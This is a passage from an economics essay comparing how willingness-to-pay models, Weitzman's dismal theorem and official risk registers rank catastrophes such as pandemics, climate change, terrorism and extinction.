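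For climate, Martin and Pindyck assumed a 20 percent chance of catastrophe in the next 50 or 60 years, which gives λ = 0.004. They called this the pessimistic end of the range. The studies they cite put the chance of 5–7°C of warming by 2100 at around 5 to 10 percent. Estimates of the damage ran from 10 to 30 percent of GDP, and they used the middle of that range. For the cost of prevention, they started from estimates that complying with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 emissions treaty, would take 1 to 3 percent of GDP. They took 2 percent and doubled it because they assumed that stabilising greenhouse gases at 450 parts per million would cost twice as much.

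Allison put the chance of nuclear terrorism within ten years at 50 percent, and other authors put it at 5 percent. The rate used is the rounded average of these two opinions. At the lower rate, λ = 0.005, WTP would be about 1 percent of consumption and the project would not be worth its cost. An attack is assumed to kill a million Americans, a loss equivalent to 1.5 percent of consumption, and to reduce GDP by 4 percent as trade shrinks and governments spend heavily to prevent another attack.

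Martin and Pindyck gave bioterrorism the same arrival rate and cost as nuclear terrorism. They assumed it would kill few people and do its harm through panic and lost trade, whereas Posner's hypothetical bioterrorist attack kills 100 million Americans.

The mega-virus figures are guesses guided by the 1918 influenza. The sources consulted called a pandemic likely but gave no probability, so the calculation assumes a 20 percent chance per decade. It also assumes that 3.5 percent of people would die, and multiplies that share by five to convert deaths into lost consumption. No estimates of the cost of prevention were found, so that cost is assumed too, as are the costs of preventing the other threats except climate change.

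The list also combines threats to different places, so no actual government faces this exact set. The virus and the climate catastrophe strike the world, the nuclear attack strikes the United States, and the floods strike an average country, which is much smaller than the United States and more easily loses 1 percent of its GDP to one disaster.

### The choice at η = 2

The best set has the highest V. At η = 2, V equals (1 + the sum of the benefits B) times the share of consumption left after costs. The next table adds one threat at a time.

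| Threat added | 1 + sum of B | Share of consumption left after costs | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 1.189 | 0.980 | 1.165 |
| Nuclear terrorism | 1.284 | 0.951 | 1.220 |
| Floods | 1.349 | 0.932 | 1.256 |
| Storms | 1.402 | 0.913 | 1.280 |
| Bioterrorism | 1.451 | 0.886 | **1.285** |
| Climate | 1.501 | 0.850 | 1.276 |
| Earthquakes | 1.513 | 0.842 | 1.273 |

V peaks at 1.285, when society averts every catastrophe except climate and earthquakes. Averting earthquakes as well lowers V to 1.282. Once society has averted the other five threats, averting the climate catastrophe is worth 3.4 percent of remaining consumption but costs 4 percent.

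Climate narrowly misses the list. It would be included if averting it cost less than 3.4 percent, or if the average loss were 22 percent instead of 20. The penalty for getting the list wrong is also small. A government that ignored interdependence and averted all seven catastrophes would still get about 96 percent of the available gain, equivalent to a permanent 27.3 percent rise in consumption, compared with 28.5 percent for the best set. Averting the mega-virus alone would provide more than half of the available gain.

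### Why climate enters at η = 4

At η = 4, society should avert the mega-virus, the climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism and floods. Bioterrorism and storms are no longer worth averting, and earthquakes still aren't. Averting storms as well would lower V only from 3.418 to 3.414.

The reason is clearest in what society would pay to avert each threat if it were the only one. Bold figures exceed the cost.

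| Catastrophe | Cost | WTP as the only threat, η = 2 | WTP as the only threat, η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 2% | **12.5%** | **14.5%** |
| Climate | 4% | 3.3% | **5.3%** |
| Nuclear terrorism | 3% | **6.3%** | **3.7%** |
| Bioterrorism | 3% | **3.2%** | 1.8% |
| Floods | 2% | **4.3%** | **2.2%** |
| Storms | 2% | **3.5%** | 1.8% |
| Earthquakes | 1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

A higher η gives more weight to disasters that would leave people very poor and less to modest losses in a richer future. It therefore nearly halves the WTP to avert bioterrorism, which is frequent and mild, and increases the WTP to avert a climate catastrophe, which is rare and severe.

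The rise for climate depends on Martin and Pindyck's assumption that the loss from each strike follows a power distribution, in which most losses are moderate but a few are enormous. With an average climate loss of 20 percent, about 6 percent of strikes destroy more than half of consumption, and 1 in 256 destroys more than three quarters. If every strike destroyed exactly 20 percent, WTP at η = 4 would be 1.6 percent instead of 5.3, and climate would stay off the list. So climate is on the list because of the assumed spread of losses, for which the range of 10 to 30 percent in the literature provides little evidence. At about η = 4.3, the assumed extremes make expected welfare minus infinity, and the formula stops working.

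At both values of η, the bold threats are exactly the ones in the best set, so the full calculation gives the same answer as judging each threat as if no others existed. This doesn't always happen, but here the threats that society leaves alone are too small to change the result. On this list, the ordinary test fails only when it uses the WTPs in the first table, which count the other six threats as background risk.

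### Time preference

Martin and Pindyck also varied the time preference rate, which economists and philosophers dispute. Their formulas give these best sets:

| δ | η = 2 | η = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | All seven | All except bioterrorism and earthquakes |
| 2% | All except climate and earthquakes | Virus, climate, nuclear terrorism, floods |
| 3% | Virus, nuclear terrorism, floods, storms | Virus, climate, nuclear terrorism, floods |
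| 4% | Virus, nuclear terrorism, floods, storms | Virus, climate, nuclear terrorism |

A more patient society averts more catastrophes, because it pays the tax from the start while many of the benefits come decades later. At η = 2, lowering δ from 2 to 1 percent adds climate to the list. With δ = 0, the rate Stern favours, society should avert all seven at η = 2, but at η = 4 expected welfare is again minus infinity. Every set in the table includes the mega-virus.

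### Pandemic losses since Covid-19

More recent evidence weakens the case for the mega-virus project. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, estimated how often epidemics of each size occur. They took the relative frequency of large and small epidemics from records going back to 1600, and the overall frequency from the last 20 years. They then added up deaths, lost output and lost schooling, valuing each death at $1.3 million, an estimate of the global VSL. They expect pandemics to cost the world an average of $712 billion a year, with deaths accounting for 73 percent.

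That figure is the constant yearly sum with the same present value as a stream of losses that grows with the economy. The expected loss in the first year is about $427 billion, or 0.45 percent of world GDP. A tax that rises with GDP would match the losses at 0.45 percent, so that percentage is the one to compare with Martin and Pindyck's. The most alarming scenario, $2.1 trillion a year, comes entirely from lowering the discount rate, which leaves the first-year loss unchanged. Removing the cap on the size of the worst pandemic, however, doubles the first-year loss to 0.9 percent of GDP.

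Even 0.9 percent is less than half of the 2 percent that Martin and Pindyck thought complete prevention would cost. On these estimates, the mega-virus project would fall from the top of the list to near the bottom and fail the cost test. Risk aversion would raise the value somewhat, but at η = 2 the value would still be below the cost.

The disagreement is mainly about deaths. Martin and Pindyck's inputs imply that pandemics kill an average of 5.5 million people a year at today's population, compared with about 240,000 for Glennerster and colleagues. A pre-Covid estimate for influenza alone was 720,000 deaths a year and a loss of 0.6 percent of world income. Glennerster and colleagues put the yearly chance of a pandemic at least as severe as Covid-19 at about 1 percent. Their curve implies that a pandemic as deadly as the 1918 influenza (32 million deaths by their count) comes about once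 in 800 years. Martin and Pindyck assumed an average pandemic about twice as deadly as that, occurring once every 50 years.

The lower figure could easily be too low. The last 20 years were unusually quiet, and Glennerster and colleagues leave out the misery of illness and isolation. We also can't infer from a record of natural epidemics how often somebody will release an engineered virus. But anyone defending an arrival rate of 0.02 for a pandemic that kills 3.5 percent of humanity has to argue that the future will be much worse than the past four centuries.

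### Damage from warming

Estimates of climate damage, by contrast, have risen, although one of the best-known high estimates has not held up. Most earlier studies compared countries' output in warmer and cooler years, and implied that a permanent 1°C rise lowers GDP by 1 to 3 percent. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, Bilal and Känzig (2024) instead studied natural swings in global temperature, caused by events such as El Niño and volcanic eruptions. They found that 1°C of permanent warming lowers world GDP by more than 20 percent.

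They argue that the older method misses most of the damage because it removes anything that affects all countries at once. Global temperature, especially ocean temperature, predicts drought, extreme heat, high winds and heavy rain better than local temperature does. These extremes account for about half of the measured effect.

In the January 2026 version of their paper, a further 2°C of warming by 2100 lowers GDP per head by 53 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 29 to 77 percent) compared with a world without that warming. Owen and Schneider, in *The Global Versus Local Identification of Macroeconomic Damages* (2026), report that the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* has now published that paper. They give the loss at 3°C above preindustrial levels as 45 percent, which they place at the upper end of current estimates. Owen and Schneider's institute still uses local temperatures, mainly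 because a single global relationship can't show which regions and industries suffer.

The harder problem for ranking is that Bilal and Känzig extrapolate from small, mostly temporary swings to large, permanent warming, even though people have more time to adapt to a slow change. The older studies have the same weakness, so it is a reason to doubt both sets of numbers rather than to prefer the low ones.

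A 2024 paper in *Nature* by Maximilian Kotz and colleagues fell between these positions, projecting a 19 percent loss of world income by mid-century. They retracted it in December 2025. Faulty data for Uzbekistan in the late 1990s had strongly influenced the results, and Eos reports that removing the country cuts the projected loss in 2100 from 62 percent to about 23 percent. The mid-century estimate changed less, falling to 17 percent according to The Independent, though the retraction note quoted by Scimex widens its range from 11–29 percent to 6–31 percent. According to *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), a statement from PIK, the researchers' institute in Potsdam, the revised analysis still finds that damages outweigh the cost of cutting emissions. The NGFS, a network of central banks and financial supervisors, had built the paper's damage estimates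 into its climate scenarios and has told users to bear the retraction in mind.

All these studies estimate gradual damage that will probably happen if emissions continue, whereas Martin and Pindyck modelled a sudden blow that probably won't. To compare the two, suppose that the loss grows in a straight line until 2100 and then stays at that share of GDP. With η = 2 and δ = 2 percent, society would pay the following to avoid it:

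| Basis for the estimate | Loss of GDP in 2100 | WTP |
|---|---|---|
| Older studies, 2°C of further warming | 2–6% | 0.6–1.9% |
| Kotz and colleagues without Uzbekistan | 23% | 8% |
| Bilal and Känzig, as published | 45% | 17% |
| Bilal and Känzig, January 2026 version | 53% | 20% |

Climate change passes the 4 percent cost test if the loss in 2100 is more than about 12 percent. Even the bottom of Bilal and Känzig's confidence interval, 29 percent, is well above that. Their own growth model, which gives more weight to these losses, puts the welfare cost at 35 percent of consumption, or 5 percent if they use local temperatures. The 5 percent figure is close to Martin and Pindyck's 4.8 percent, but it is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

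If climate were added to the list at η = 2, every threat already on the list would stay there. Once society has averted a threat, the size of that threat no longer affects the value of averting the others. Averting bioterrorism would still be worth slightly more than its 3 percent cost, and only earthquakes would be left out.

Other work from 2026 mostly suggests that climate damage will be higher. Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner, in *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages*, found that allowing for different amounts of warming in different seasons adds about 16 percent to estimated mid-century damage. An increase of that size would raise the WTP to avert climate change, if it were the only threat, from 3.3 to 3.9 percent, still just short of the assumed cost. PIK's *Rising emissions have locked-in future climate impacts* (2026) summarises a review by more than 70 scientists, who conclude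 that the economic and social costs are greater than previously understood. But estimates still vary widely, and Science Media Center Germany's *Was kostet der Klimawandel?* (2026), a fact sheet for journalists, warns that results can differ considerably with the method and the kinds of damage included.

### What cutting emissions costs now

The 4 percent cost of averting a climate catastrophe also looks somewhat high. Bilal and Känzig cite an average of $80 per tonne of carbon dioxide for policies that reduce emissions. The world emits roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, so eliminating all emissions at that price would cost $3.2 trillion, a little under 3 percent of world GDP. The Kotz team's original comparison gives a similar figure. Eos quotes Anders Levermann, a member of the team, as saying that damages would be six times the cost of meeting the Paris Agreement's targets, and a sixth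 of 19 percent is about 3 percent.

At a cost of 3 percent, climate belongs on the list at η = 2 even with Martin and Pindyck's original figures for its likelihood and damage, since V rises from 1.285 to 1.290. This is weak evidence, because $80 is an average for current policies and the last tonnes will be much more expensive to remove than the first. Ending emissions also would not undo the warming that has already occurred.

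Governments can compare the cost of removing one more tonne with the damage it would do, instead of deciding about all 40 billion tonnes at once. Bilal and Känzig estimate that damage at more than $1,200 per tonne using global temperature, or $149 using local temperatures. Either figure justifies many reductions that cost $80 per tonne, if governments count the harm to everyone in the world. A government that counts only harm to its own country would reject those reductions if it used the lower figure. With the higher figure, Bilal and Känzig find that the United States would gain from acting alone.

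### Constant, independent and completely preventable

The calculation also depends on three simplifications. The first is that each catastrophe has a constant arrival rate, which Martin and Pindyck admit is wrong for climate. Suppose the chance of a climate catastrophe within 55 years is still 20 percent, but none can happen in the first 30. At η = 2, the WTP to avert it, if it were the only threat, falls from 3.3 to 2.4 percent, even though the arrival rate after year 30 is more than twice the original constant rate. Delay therefore weakens the case for averting a climate catastrophe in this model, at least if the catastrophe is sudden.

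Independence is a poor assumption for several of the pairs. Warming causes some floods and storms, so preventing it would provide part of the benefit of averting those two. The costs overlap too. Martin and Pindyck count the cost of rapid vaccine production under both the mega-virus and bioterrorism, and the cost of extra intelligence work under both kinds of terrorism. If sharing halved the cost of averting bioterrorism to 1.5 percent, bioterrorism would return to the list at η = 4. Storms would return if storms and floods shared even a small part of the cost of moving coastal homes.

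Complete prevention is the least realistic of the three assumptions, and it makes the most difference for pandemics. Glennerster and colleagues propose building enough vaccine capacity to immunise 70 percent of the world within six months of a new virus appearing. This would cost $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year, or less than 0.01 percent of world GDP when spread over time. They expect a net gain of more than $500 billion compared with waiting for a pandemic before investing. That gain is only about 6 percent of the expected loss from the next major pandemic, but the plan would cost a tiny fraction of the 2 percent of GDP that Martin and Pindyck assumed for removing the threat altogether.

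## How the frameworks handle extinction, extreme tails and future people

Martin and Pindyck's seven threats nearly always leave people with most of their consumption. Their method behaves very differently when a catastrophe could destroy almost all consumption, because with η above 1, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. At η = 2, utility is −1/C, so it falls to −100 when 1 percent of consumption remains and to −10,000 when 0.01 percent remains.

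The table shows the weight x that such a catastrophe has in their model at η = 2 if it strikes once in a million years on average.

| Share of consumption lost | Weight x |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.000001 |
| 99% | 0.0001 |
| 99.99% | 0.01 |
| 99.9975% | 0.04 |

In the third row, the event has the same weight as a disaster that halves consumption once a century. In the last row, with δ and growth at 2 percent, expected welfare is minus infinity. The ranking depends on whether a catastrophe would destroy 99.99 or 99.9975 percent of consumption, which nobody could tell in advance.

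Martin and Pindyck avoid this by assuming that catastrophes "cannot be too fat-tailed". In their power distribution with parameter β, the average loss is 1/(β + 1), and welfare can be finite only if β is greater than η − 1. This rules out any threat with an average loss of 50 percent or more at η = 2, or 25 percent or more at η = 4. The condition does not depend on the arrival rate, so at η = 4 a threat with an average loss of 25 percent would be infinitely bad even if it struck once in a billion years, and society would give up almost everything to remove it. With two such threats, the framework could no longer rank threats, because removing either one would still leave welfare at minus infinity.

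### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that climate change may really have a tail this fat. A fat tail means that the probability of an outcome falls more slowly than exponentially as the outcome gets more extreme. He asked how much consumption a society would give up today for one extra guaranteed unit about two centuries from now. The worse the future might be, the more that unit is worth. His "dismal theorem" follows in five steps:

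1. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a known spread. Huge losses are then so improbable that the extra unit has a finite value.
2. In practice nobody knows the spread. For climate change it depends on how strongly the planet responds to greenhouse gases, which scientists have to estimate from limited evidence.
3. Averaging over all the possible spreads turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution. Its tails shrink only as a power of the size of the loss. More data make them thinner, but no finite amount of data restores the bell curve.
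4. The value of an extra unit of consumption grows exponentially with the fall in the logarithm of consumption. Exponential growth eventually outpaces any power, so the expected value of the extra unit is infinite.
5. Weitzman then puts a floor under consumption, which makes the value finite. As the floor approaches zero, the value rises without limit.

Weitzman's dismal theorem requires only some risk aversion and a loss with no known upper bound, so it could apply to several threats at once. Weitzman listed biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, strangelets, pandemics, runaway computer systems and nuclear proliferation as the other threats serious enough to compare with climate change.

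### Why Weitzman put climate first

He compared climate change in detail with only two other dangers. One was genetically modified crops, which might spread their genes into wild plants. He thought this unlikely to end in catastrophe because natural selection has already acted on countless combinations of genes, and the genes useful in crops have no obvious advantage in the wild. The other was a large asteroid impact, which has a small and fairly well-known probability.

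For climate change, Weitzman averaged the upper estimates from 22 studies and added a rough allowance for methane and carbon dioxide escaping from warming soils and seabeds. This gave a 5 percent chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C. An asteroid of the size that strikes once in 100 million years has a 1 in 500,000 chance of hitting within two centuries. On these figures, warming of more than 20°C is 5,000 times as likely as the asteroid strike, though Weitzman puts the ratio at roughly 10,000.

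Martin Weitzman called his climate probabilities "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", and they now look too high. The studies he averaged implied a 5 percent chance of more than 7°C of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged that a doubling would very likely cause between 2°C and 5°C of warming.

Weitzman also argued that the current rise in carbon dioxide is unprecedented. Over the previous 800,000 years, carbon dioxide stayed between about 180 and 280 parts per million and never rose by more than 25 parts in a thousand years. By 2009 it had reached 385, after rising by 25 in a decade. The lack of precedent is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, but it does not show that climate change is more dangerous than the threats he did not examine, because an engineered virus or a runaway computer system would also be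 unprecedented. Weitzman conceded that his ranking might be "little more than raw intuition".

### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus built one of the standard models of climate economics. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he accepted that the choice of probability distribution matters but argued that the theorem's conditions are too restrictive for many uncertain situations. He also objected that if the theorem were right, people would "dissolve in a sea of anxiety" over an endless list of infinitely bad outcomes.

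In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) called this objection guilt by association. He replied that only half a dozen or so threats are serious candidates, and that the existence of other threats is no reason to ignore the tail for climate change. His reply supports taking climate change seriously, but it does not help a government choose between climate change and the other threats, because infinite losses cannot be ranked.

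Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, criticized the utility function. Suppose $10 trillion would deflect an asteroid that might wipe out all consumption. With η above 1 and no floor on utility, society should pay even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10^20. Since no society would behave this way, Nordhaus suggested treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely so.

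He also pointed out that the theorem does not include policies. If nothing can stop the largest asteroids, those impacts happen with or without a defence programme and should not affect the decision to fund it. But an analyst has to remove such outcomes before calculating the programme's benefit, because subtracting one infinite loss from another gives no defined answer.

Nordhaus looked for fat tails in ten-year falls in output across 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. He estimated an exponent that plays the same role as Martin and Pindyck's β. For all large falls it was 4.2, which means that halving the share of output left makes an event about 18 times rarer. Using a more cautious value of 3, he calculated that the expected welfare loss becomes infinite only when η is 4 or more, which he considered higher than people's normal risk aversion.

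The evidence is less reassuring than he suggests. For falls of more than 70 percent, the exponent was only 2.4, with a wide margin of error. With that exponent, welfare is infinitely bad under Martin and Pindyck's condition if η exceeds 3.4, and they use η = 4 in half of their seven-threat results. The record also covers only national disasters, during which the rest of the world could still trade and send aid.

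Nordhaus's published version, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), was more modest and found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis should apply. Weitzman did not want to abandon cost-benefit analysis either. He agreed that analysts can easily remove the infinity, but warned that the answer would then depend on how they did it.

### Four ways to keep the loss finite

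Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, shows how sensitive the answer is. He compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed probability distribution for warming. Both give about a 10 percent chance of more than 4.5°C, but the chance of more than 20°C is about 1 in 22,000 with the thin tail and 1 in 60 with the fat one. In his model, warming of T degrees leaves a share 1/(1 + T) of consumption, so 10°C destroys 91 percent of it.

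Pindyck then assumes that an extra unit of consumption stops gaining value once losses reach some level. In the table, the two distributions represent two separate threats. The table uses his formulas at η = 2 to show the expected value of an extra unit of consumption under each threat, with its value today set to 1.

| Loss at which the value stops rising | Thin-tailed threat | Fat-tailed threat |
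|---|---|---|
| 89% | 12.2 | 11.0 |
| 91% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 94% | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 98% | 13.0 | 39.3 |
| Never | 13.0 | infinite |

Moving the start of the cap from a loss of 89 percent to a loss of 91 percent changes the top-ranked threat from the thin-tailed one to the fat-tailed one. Economists have no data that would let them choose between two values that close.

A floor on consumption works in much the same way and also makes extinction a finite loss. The other three methods are to add a constant to utility so that death counts as zero, to use the value of a statistical life (VSL), and to state a value for civilisation directly. All four amount to choosing how many units of utility each person loses if everyone dies.

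To see the effect, compare a 50 percent chance of losing 20 percent of income for life with a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction. At η = 2, losing 20 percent of income costs 0.25 units of utility, so the expected loss is 0.125 units. People would give up 11 percent of their consumption to remove that risk. What they would pay to remove the extinction risk depends on the method:

| How the analyst limits the loss | Utility lost per person | WTP to remove the extinction risk |
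|---|---|---|
| VSL of 7 times lifetime consumption | 7 | 0.7% |
| Constant that makes life worthless below 5% of today's consumption | 19 | 1.9% |
| Floor at 1% of today's consumption | 99 | 9.0% |
| Civilisation valued at 1,000 times consumption per person | 1,000 | 50% |

Extinction ranks above the income loss only in the last row.

Weitzman combined the last two methods. His floor comes from the formula Martin and Pindyck use to convert a death into lost consumption, with a larger number in place of their s = 7. He took 100 as a first approximation from studies of the VSL, and 1,000 as a possible value for civilisation. At η = 2, a 0.5 percent chance of losing civilisation is worth 83 percent of consumption with 1,000, 33 percent with 100 and 3.4 percent with 7.

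Much of the gap between 7 and 100 comes from a difference in units. Martin and Pindyck compare the VSL with a lifetime's consumption, while Weitzman compares it with a single year's. Measured against 40 years of consumption, Weitzman's 100 becomes 2.5, which lowers the 33 percent to 1.2 percent. A permanent sacrifice should be compared with lifetime consumption, so a figure of 100 or 1,000 is far too high for the deaths of people now alive. Such a figure has to represent something else, such as the loss of future generations.

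Adding a constant raises another difficulty, because the constant has to be large enough to make death worse than a severe loss of consumption. In their 2020 working paper, Martin and Pindyck consider a person who consumes one unit in each of two periods, at η = 2, and dies just before the second. If death took away only the one unit of utility that the second period's consumption seems to provide, it would be less bad than losing 75 percent of that consumption, which lowers utility by three units. Using the VSL to set the constant gives the first row of the table again.

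Even a well-chosen constant does not limit the harm from extreme income losses, because utility falls without bound as survivors get poorer. Martin and Pindyck's treatment of death has the same problem. At η = 2 and s = 7, a death counts as a loss of 87.5 percent of consumption, so a climate disaster that took away 95 percent of everyone's consumption would count as worse than one that killed everybody.

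This affects their best-known result. At η = 4 and s = 7, death is equivalent to losing 64 percent of consumption. If no single strike can count as worse than that, the WTP to avert the climate catastrophe falls from 18 percent to 9 percent when the other six threats are present. If climate were the only threat, the WTP would fall from 5.3 to 3.3 percent, below the 4 percent cost of averting it. In the full calculation, storms then replace climate on the list of threats worth averting. So at η = 4, climate is on the list only because the model counts some income losses as worse than death.

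### Counting future people

None of these limits determines how much the people who would have lived after an extinction matter. Martin and Pindyck write that there is no consensus on the social value of more or fewer people, and they try to leave the question open. But their equation implies an answer. It compares the actual population with the larger one that would have existed without pandemics and treats everyone missing as dead, so a child who is never born because of a pandemic counts the same as a person killed by one.

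They also note that because utility is negative when η is above 1, a larger population lowers total welfare. Taken literally, this implies that a world with no people would be best. To count future people as a benefit, an analyst has to add a constant to utility, and no observed behaviour shows how large it should be.

The estimated value of preventing extinction varies enormously with how many future people are counted. Posner accounted for them by doubling the number of people alive. In a 2007 article on reducing the risk of human extinction, Jason Matheny tried to count all later generations. He considered a $20 billion asteroid defence that would halve a one-in-a-million chance of extinction over a century. If 10 billion people would otherwise live at any time for another 1.6 million years, the defence saves 8 billion years of life on average, at $2.50 each. Counting only people now alive,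 with 40 years left on average, the cost is $100,000 per year of life, or $50,000 with Posner's doubling.

The same choice can reverse the order of the two risks compared above. Suppose the 20 percent income loss lasts for one generation, while extinction removes every later generation as well. Each generation is the same size and equally well off, and losing it costs 7 units of utility per person. The expected losses, per person now alive, are:

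| Generations counted | Income loss (50% chance) | Extinction (1 in 1,000) | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The living only | 0.125 | 0.007 | Income loss |
| The living and one more (Posner) | 0.125 | 0.014 | Income loss |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.070 | Income loss |
| 18 | 0.125 | 0.126 | Extinction |
| 40,000 (Matheny) | 0.125 | 280 | Extinction |

On Matheny's assumptions, extinction ranks first as long as each future person is given more than about 1/2,400 of the weight of a person alive today.

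The reversal depends on the income loss being temporary. Without economic growth, a permanent income loss would stay 18 times as large as the extinction loss however many generations the analyst counted, because each added generation would increase both losses in the same proportion. With growth and a constant of 8, which matches s = 7 at today's consumption, people in later generations are richer, so they lose more by dying and less from a 20 percent cut in income. If consumption grows by 2 percent a year, the extinction loss exceeds even a permanent income loss once the analyst counts 29 generations of 40 years each.

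Antoine Bommier, Bruno Lanz and Stéphane Zuber (2015) built the risk of extinction into a climate model by letting pollution raise the chance of a final collapse. The standard method adds up wellbeing over time and averages it over possible futures, so it ranks a guaranteed span of good years equally with a gamble on a longer or shorter span with the same average. They showed that a society averse to such gambles should cut pollution much more than one that follows the standard method, even if the two would behave identically without a risk of collapse.

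Aurélie Méjean, Antonin Pottier, Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber (2020) varied the value placed on population size, from counting only average wellbeing to counting total wellbeing. They found that a preference for large populations favours the most ambitious climate policy. In most cases, a low aversion to inequality does too, since it gives more weight to the lives of richer descendants. Raising η, the aversion to inequality, can therefore move climate change up a ranking of income losses while reducing the weight on the future lives that extinction would prevent.

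Climate change and extinction can also overlap in these models. If warming could end humanity, part of the value of preventing extinction counts as a benefit of climate policy.

### When the loss arrives

Time preference affects how two threats rank even when they do the same total harm. Suppose one causes its whole loss of wellbeing in ten years, and the other spreads an equal loss evenly over the next century. The table shows how much of each loss remains after discounting.

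| Time preference rate δ | Loss in ten years | Loss spread over a century | Ratio | Ratio if both are shares of a growing income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 90% | 63% | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 3% | 74% | 32% | 2.3 | 3.1 |

At a 3 percent discount rate, the slow threat has to do 2.3 times as much total harm to rank equally. The last column assumes η = 2 and growth of 2 percent a year. Later losses then fall on richer people and count for less, so even an analyst with no time preference would rank the early loss first.

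Time preference also limits how much future people can count. With a steady population and equal wellbeing, all the years lost to an extinction ten years from now are worth about 90 years of present wellbeing at δ = 1 percent, and 25 years at 3 percent. In the example with the one-generation income loss, extinction ranks first only if δ is below about 0.14 percent. At 1 or 3 percent, the income loss ranks first even if humanity would otherwise last for millions of years.

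Weitzman thought the debate about discounting might matter less than the debate about how bad a climate disaster could be. He acknowledged that the most extreme warming would probably come late. Its weight in the analysis therefore depends on both the discount rate and the size of the loss. Discounting makes the loss of civilisation negligible if it is distant enough, whatever value is placed on civilisation, but for a disaster at any given date, a high enough value makes the loss dominate.

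Suppose a climate collapse in 200 years would reduce each person's utility by 1,000 units, and another threat, equally likely, would reduce it by 7 units in ten years. At a discount rate (δ) of 1 percent, the climate loss is equivalent to 135 units today and the other loss to about 6. At 3 percent, the figures are 2.5 and 5, so the other threat ranks higher even though the climate loss is about 140 times larger before discounting.

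Preventing a loss that would come late can still require spending early. According to figures Weitzman cites, about 35 percent of the carbon dioxide added to the atmosphere remains after a century and 20 percent after a thousand years. If a government waited until it could see extreme warming coming, most of the carbon dioxide causing it might already be in the atmosphere.

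## Official and expert rankings that do not use willingness to pay

Governments mostly compare catastrophes without calculating willingness to pay (WTP), so officials rarely have to put a value on the loss of civilisation. Some describe each threat separately, some score scenarios by likelihood and impact on a grid, and some add up average yearly losses. Other organisations ask people which risks worry them most. The method largely determines whether climate change, pandemics and AI appear on the same list.

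### RAND's six threats

In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required the Department of Homeland Security to coordinate an expert assessment. The law, as quoted in Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* (2024), defines an existential risk as one that could end in human extinction, and a global catastrophic risk as one that could significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide. Ordinary floods, storms and earthquakes, three of Martin and Pindyck's seven threats, would meet neither definition.

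The research organisation RAND announced its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) on 31 October 2024. It covers AI, asteroids, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. For each threat, it describes the causes, the uncertainties and whether the risk is likely to change over the next decade. According to the abstract carried by the bookseller Menrva Books (2024), it estimates likelihood and consequences only "where feasible". That leaves no common unit for ranking AI against a supervolcano. The assessment also lists ways to reduce each threat, which could help an official decide how to spend money already set aside for pandemics, but not how to divide a budget between pandemics and AI.

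Willis and colleagues count natural and engineered pandemics as one threat, whereas Martin and Pindyck treat the mega-virus and bioterrorism as separate threats. Splitting a threat is harmless in Martin and Pindyck's model, where the benefits of averting threats add, but in a simple ranking each part places lower than the whole would.

### The British grid

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, is the public version of the government's National Security Risk Assessment. It contains 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), also by the UK Government, explains the scoring. For each risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. They score its impact from 1 to 5 across seven dimensions, including human welfare,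 essential services and the economy. Panels of experts from industry, charities, universities and local bodies then challenge the results.

Likelihood is also scored from 1 to 5. The top band starts at 25 percent because every event on the register is fairly unlikely. The government assesses the likelihood of accidents and natural disasters over five years, but of attacks over two, because malicious threats change faster. The last two columns convert the bands into yearly arrival rates, λ.

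| Score | Chance of the scenario | λ, accidents and natural disasters | λ, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% | below 0.0004 | below 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.0004–0.002 | 0.001–0.005 |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.002–0.010 | 0.005–0.026 |
| 4 | 5–25% | 0.010–0.058 | 0.026–0.14 |
| 5 | above 25% | above 0.058 | above 0.14 |

The UK Government's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for an earlier edition, says that both kinds of risk are scored on one scale to allow like-for-like comparison. But the different time windows prevent this, because an event that happens once in fifty years on average scores 4 if it is a natural disaster and 3 if it is an attack.

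A pandemic scenario in which up to half the population falls ill scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood. Martin and Pindyck's rate of 0.02 for a mega-virus falls in the same likelihood band. Glennerster and colleagues estimate the chance of a pandemic at least as severe as Covid-19 at about 1 percent a year, or 4.9 percent over five years, which would score 3 for likelihood.

Climate change and AI are not on the grid. The government classes both as chronic risks, which gradually weaken the economy or security over many years, and assesses them by a different method. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 such risks. When a member of parliament asked how the register had considered climate tipping points, the minister Dan Jarvis replied that it focuses on events that require an emergency response and are likely to occur within two to five years (Parallel Parliament,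 *Climate Change*, 2025). The register does include heatwaves and floods, and officials consider how AI could make cyberattacks faster and easier, but readers cannot use the grid to compare climate change or AI with a pandemic.

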